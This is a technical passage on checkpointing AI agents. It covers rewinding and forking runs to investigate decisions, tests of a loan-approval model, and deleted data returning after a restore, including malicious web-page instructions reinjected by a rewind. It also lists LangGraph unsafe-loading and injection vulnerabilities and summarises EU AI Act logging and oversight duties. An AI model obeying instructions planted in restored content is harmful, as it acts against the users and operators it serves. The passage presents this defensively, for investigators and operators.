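A log records what an agent decided, while a checkpoint lets an investigator return to the state just before the decision, change one input and run the model again. Suppose the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier after reading an ambiguous email. The investigator can fork from before the payment, remove the email from one branch, leave it in another, and run both several times. These runs have to use a simulated bank so that they don't send real money.

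Arslan's tests of Janus include a comparison of this kind, although each run started from the beginning of an application rather than from a restored checkpoint. A language model processed 50 invented loan applications for a bank with a limit of €5,000 per loan. When the prompt stated the limit, the model approved no loans above it. When Arslan removed that sentence and ran the applications again, the model approved three loans over the limit, but it also rejected 11 ordinary applications because the amounts seemed inconsistent.

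The missing sentence had also contained the only statement that amounts were in cents, so removing it had changed two things. When Arslan left out the limit but stated the unit, the model approved six loans over the limit and 18 of the 20 ordinary applications. An investigator who stopped after the first comparison would have underestimated the limit's effect.

Arslan also reused the model's recorded readings of the applications but replaced its later recommendation with a program that approved everything. This works like a fork that reads saved results up to the step under study. The test showed what the remaining safeguards would do if the model's judgment failed completely. Of 44 applications with a usable amount, 20 were over the limit, and the payment check stopped all 20.

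A resampled decision is evidence of how the model tends to behave in that situation, but it may differ from the original output, which is available only if something saved it at the time. Arslan repeated ten applications with five random seeds each, using the last version of the prompt, and one application was approved with some seeds and refused with others. Even with the same prompt, seed and temperature, one of the 50 recorded readings differed between two sets of runs.

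Rare mistakes are hard to reproduce. If an agent pays the wrong supplier in 1% of runs from a given state, the chance that none of 100 resamples repeats the mistake is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. Failing to reproduce a wrong payment is therefore poor evidence that the agent didn't make it. The model and the tool results may also have changed since the event, in which case the resamples come from a somewhat different agent.

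### Data that a restore brings back

The checkpoint history contains much of the data the agent has handled, including customers' addresses, passwords that users paste into messages and text from any website it has read. Deleting something from the current state does not remove it from older checkpoints or other branches.

If a customer asks a company to delete their address and the company removes it from the agent's current state, a rewind to last week's checkpoint restores the address, and the agent may use it. Similarly, if someone removes a web page containing malicious instructions from the conversation, a rewind to a checkpoint saved while the page was still in the conversation restores the instructions. One remedy is to keep a list of deletions outside the recovery boundary and apply it after every restore, before the agent continues. As with machine snapshots, it is safer to replace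 passwords and access keys.

When Claude Code summarises part of a session to save space in the model's context, the original messages stay in the session's transcript, where the agent can still consult them.

Retention settings may cover only part of the data. Claude Code's `cleanupPeriodDays` setting controls how long file snapshots last, but a company may have copies of the same data in backups, logs and other agents' checkpoints. Checkpoints are needed only while someone might want to restore them, but an investigation may begin months later. It therefore makes sense to delete checkpoints fairly soon and keep a separate log with only the details an investigation needs.

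Encryption protects the data in a stolen copy of the database. It doesn't stop a restore from bringing old data back, because the agent's program needs the key to read its own checkpoints. But it can help with deletion if the system encrypts each person's data with a separate key, since destroying that key makes the person's data unreadable in every copy at once. Janus does this for its log, and leaves the encrypted records in place so that the chain of hashes remains intact. It can't yet remove records whose retention period has ended.

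### Invalid checkpoints and unsafe loading

A checkpoint can also contain invalid state. Khan tested whether frameworks accept state that doesn't match the format the developer declared. LangGraph 1.2.9 saved such state without an error with all three storage options, as did every release tested back to 1.0.5. AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 was the only framework in the study to reject altered state with an error.

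In the invoice workflow, `amount` should be a whole number. If `read` returned the text "500 USD" instead, LangGraph could save it, and the error might not appear until `pay` tried to use it. Any fork from that checkpoint would start with the same bad value. Khan's REMIT package adds a check that rejects invalid state before it is saved, and developers can write a similar check at the end of each node.

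A format check can't detect that a saved value was changed from 500 to 5,000, since both are whole numbers. To detect that, a program has to sign each checkpoint when saving it and verify the signature when loading it, with the signing key stored separately from the database.

Loading a checkpoint carries its own risk because the library turns stored data back into program objects. If the library accepts too many kinds of object, loading can run code that the developer never wrote. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025) describes a flaw of this type in LangGraph's default method for saving checkpoints. GitLab lists another in LangGraph itself, CVE-2026-28277, and OSV's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) describes a third, published in June.

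Other flaws allow *injection*, where a library builds a database query from outside input without properly checking it, so the input can change what the query does. OSV's *CVE-2025-67644* and *CVE-2026-27022* and MITRE's *CVE-2026-48121* describe injection flaws in three of LangGraph's storage options.

| Advisory | Flaw | Affected versions | Fix |
| - | - | - | - |
| CVE-2025-64439 | Unsafe loading of stored objects | `langgraph-checkpoint` before 3.0 | 3.0 |
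| CVE-2026-28277 | Unsafe loading of stored objects | `langgraph` before 1.0.10 | 1.0.10 |
| CVE-2026-48775 | Unsafe loading of stored objects | `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.1.0 and earlier | A release after 4.1.0 |
| CVE-2025-67644 | Injection, SQLite | SQLite checkpointer 3.0.0 and earlier | 3.0.1 |
| CVE-2026-27022 | Injection, Redis (JavaScript) | Redis checkpointer before 1.0.2 | 1.0.2 |
| CVE-2026-48121 | Injection, MongoDB (JavaScript) | MongoDB checkpointer before 1.3.1 | 1.3.1 |

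The library that contains the SQLite checkpointer also has a store for an agent's long-term data. GitLab's *CVE-2025-8709* (2025) reports an injection flaw in version 2.0.10 of that library that could expose stored passwords and API keys. A 2026 entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langgraph-Checkpoint-Sqlite package* describes a simpler error, in which a search limited to one customer's records could also return those of another customer whose name began with the same characters.

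The flaw from June 2026 matters only if someone can change stored checkpoints, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langgraph-Checkpoint package*. Operators should therefore restrict write access to the checkpoint database as carefully as changes to the agent's code.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on logging and human control for high-risk AI systems. Most agents probably aren't high-risk, and an agent that only pays a company's invoices is unlikely to be. Arslan points out that an agent that assesses whether people qualify for a loan is high-risk.

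The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. The article doesn't mention checkpoints or require a tamper-evident log, though Arslan notes that separate EU rules for the financial sector call for protection against tampering and deletion.

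Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use a high-risk AI system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, such as those on personal data, provide otherwise. The same minimum applies to the companies that supply these systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the EU AI Act. A checkpoint store that deletes its contents after 30 days would not meet this minimum if it were the only log.

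*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs aren't enough when people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. For an agent that can rewind, a useful log would record who rewound it, to which checkpoint, and what that person knew about its earlier effects.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A rewind button alone may not be enough to reverse an output or stop a system safely. If a lending agent has wrongly refused a loan, restoring its conversation doesn't notify the applicant that the refusal no longer stands. If someone stops an agent between a bank transfer and the next checkpoint, the agent will resume from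 a state that doesn't include the transfer. Stopping at the end of a super-step, as LangGraph can now do, is safer.

These duties don't apply yet. Under an amending law of July 2026, published in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, the requirements for logging and human control start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I. A system already in use before its date generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. But suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.
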